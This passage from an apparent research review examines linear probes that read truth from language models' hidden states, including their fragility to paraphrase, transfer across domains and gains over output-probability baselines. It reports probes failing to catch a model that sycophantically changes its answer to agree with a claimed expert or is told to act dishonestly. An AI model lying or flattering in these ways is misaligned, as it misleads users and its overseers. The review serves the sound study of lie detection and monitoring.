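Probe scores fell fastest for the largest model. They barely fell for Gemma, but that doesn't necessarily mean its representation is robust, because a probe that never worked could also score the same on every version of the statements. Several slopes for linear probes on Gemma are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which would fit that explanation. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its probe scored only 0.59 on the original statements.

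The scores fell about as fast on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in their original form as on the full set, so the model's lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Translation also lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the only cause.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. Some of the alterations may have changed or obscured the facts, though. Deleting one character from "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" can change the number, and a few typos in a short sentence can make its key name unrecognisable. Natural paraphrases would be a fairer test, but Haller and colleagues say these are hard to generate reliably.

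Some experiments train a new probe on each altered version of the statements, so a lower score means that true and false statements have become harder to separate. A detector in use keeps its existing weights, so its score can fall even when the statements are still separable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before concluding that a representation has changed. For example, SAPLMA failed on negated statements until it was retrained on them.

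*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a fixed direction on paraphrased questions in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction separated the two classes almost perfectly on the original questions (AUROC of at least 0.9997). Replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back lowered the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. The fine-tuning may have tied the direction unusually closely to the original wording, so ordinary models might show a smaller drop.

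A probe that depends on wording can flag true sentences and miss false ones. Suppose it gives "The Sun is a star." a suspicion score of 0, "The Sun is a planet." a score of 0.5, and the true but unusually worded "A star, the Sun is." a score of 3. Any threshold low enough to flag the false sentence also flags the unusually worded true one, while a threshold above 3 flags neither. Such a probe is especially likely to miss substitutions, such as "planet" for "star", because they leave the sentence's form intact.

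### Directions that do transfer

Some probes learn more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and short phrases in Marks and Tegmark's statements, and on most of the datasets they did little better than chance. A harder test used number comparisons for training and English translations of Spanish words for testing. The wording-only classifier was 49% accurate, while Marks and Tegmark's probes for the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models were both 97% accurate. The false translations give the wrong English word, so the result is good evidence that a probe can detect substitutions on a topic it wasn't trained on.

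That success depended on training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. When trained on "larger than" alone, the wording-only classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. This would happen if it had learned which numbers appear in true statements, because swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth but leaves the numbers the same. The 13B model's probe was only 7% accurate, so it had probably learned something similar. The 70B model's probe was 55% accurate.

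*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. Ying and colleagues tested linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, so its style could have helped the probes, but the ethical statements came from an existing dataset.

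The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. With the labels reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score near 0. A score near 0.5 means the probes no longer separated true statements from false ones, even though many of the statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset of mostly swapped values.

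A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that they share no direction. Ying and colleagues then removed the directions that worked across domains and trained new probes on what was left. These still detected truth in their own domain but were near chance in the others. A probe trained on a single dataset can therefore mix directions that work across domains with directions that work only in its own.

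This work also shows why a cosine of 0.12 can be misleading. Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors of two probes, *w*₁ and *w*₂, using

*r* = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √((*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test states. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, take the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and suppose that states vary with a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the scores have a correlation above 0.99 because the second dimension hardly affects them.

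Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The fit is close partly because a probe trained on the test domain separates that domain's classes almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. Calculating the measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it can explain a failed transfer but can't be used to predict one in advance. The mean shifts' failure to transfer to a model's own answers is therefore stronger evidence than their low cosines.

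Another experiment by Ying and colleagues comes close to testing substitutions. They paired the correct answer to each of about 1,000 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and then shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the truth directions. The domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, whereas the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The shifts had almost no effect on questions where the model had initially given the wrong answer a higher probability. Directions that help a probe detect falsehoods may therefore have little effect on which of two names the model chooses.

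It is easier to study why a model would form a general truth direction in an artificial setting. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used training texts made of two facts, each linking a subject to an attribute. In each text, the attributes were either both correct or both replaced with random ones. Detecting that the first fact is wrong helps a model predict the second, and true and false texts became linearly separable in the model's hidden states. The true and false texts did not differ in style, so a truth signal can develop from substitutions alone, at least when the model has learned the facts.

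### What hidden states add to output probabilities

A model may give a substituted word, such as "planet" after "The Sun is a", a low probability. This is enough to flag the word as a possible error, and a probe at the full stop might mostly be detecting traces of that low probability. To justify reading hidden states, a probe should outperform a detector that uses only the text and the output probabilities.

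Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this difference. Their baseline combined the question, the answer, its format, token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers. They then added the score of a linear probe on the hidden states. In one task, a model had to recall the catalogue identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness. The other consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The AUROCs were:

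| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states help in all four cases, but much less than their scores alone would lead one to expect, because much of their information is also available from the output. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added that explanation to the baseline, the gain on multiple choice fell from 0.060 to 0.039. If the hidden states and the output were independent and their scores normally distributed, the squares of their *d′* values would add. The combined AUROC on multiple choice would then be 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama, well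 above the actual 0.85 and 0.81.

The task with identifiers is a poor test of substitution. Li and colleagues counted a response as wrong only if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. Identifiers could also appear in both the training and the test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.98, which it could have done largely by remembering which ones exist. Multiple choice is closer to substitution because the model picks a wrong option over the right one, though the options can be whole phrases.

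An average gain also doesn't show which errors the hidden states help to detect. Hidden states should help most when the model is confident in a wrong word, as with associated hallucinations, where the answer's probability didn't help. Randomly swapped words are often improbable, so tests that use them may show little of this benefit.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data in which false answers have high probability. The model is instructed to give a factually wrong answer, which then receives more than 99% of the combined probability of the right and wrong answers. The probe reads an end marker that is the same after both answers. With this data, a probe can't succeed by treating improbable words as false, but it could learn to detect whether the answer follows the instruction. Including examples with and without the instruction, all labelled by factual accuracy,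 would make both shortcuts unreliable.
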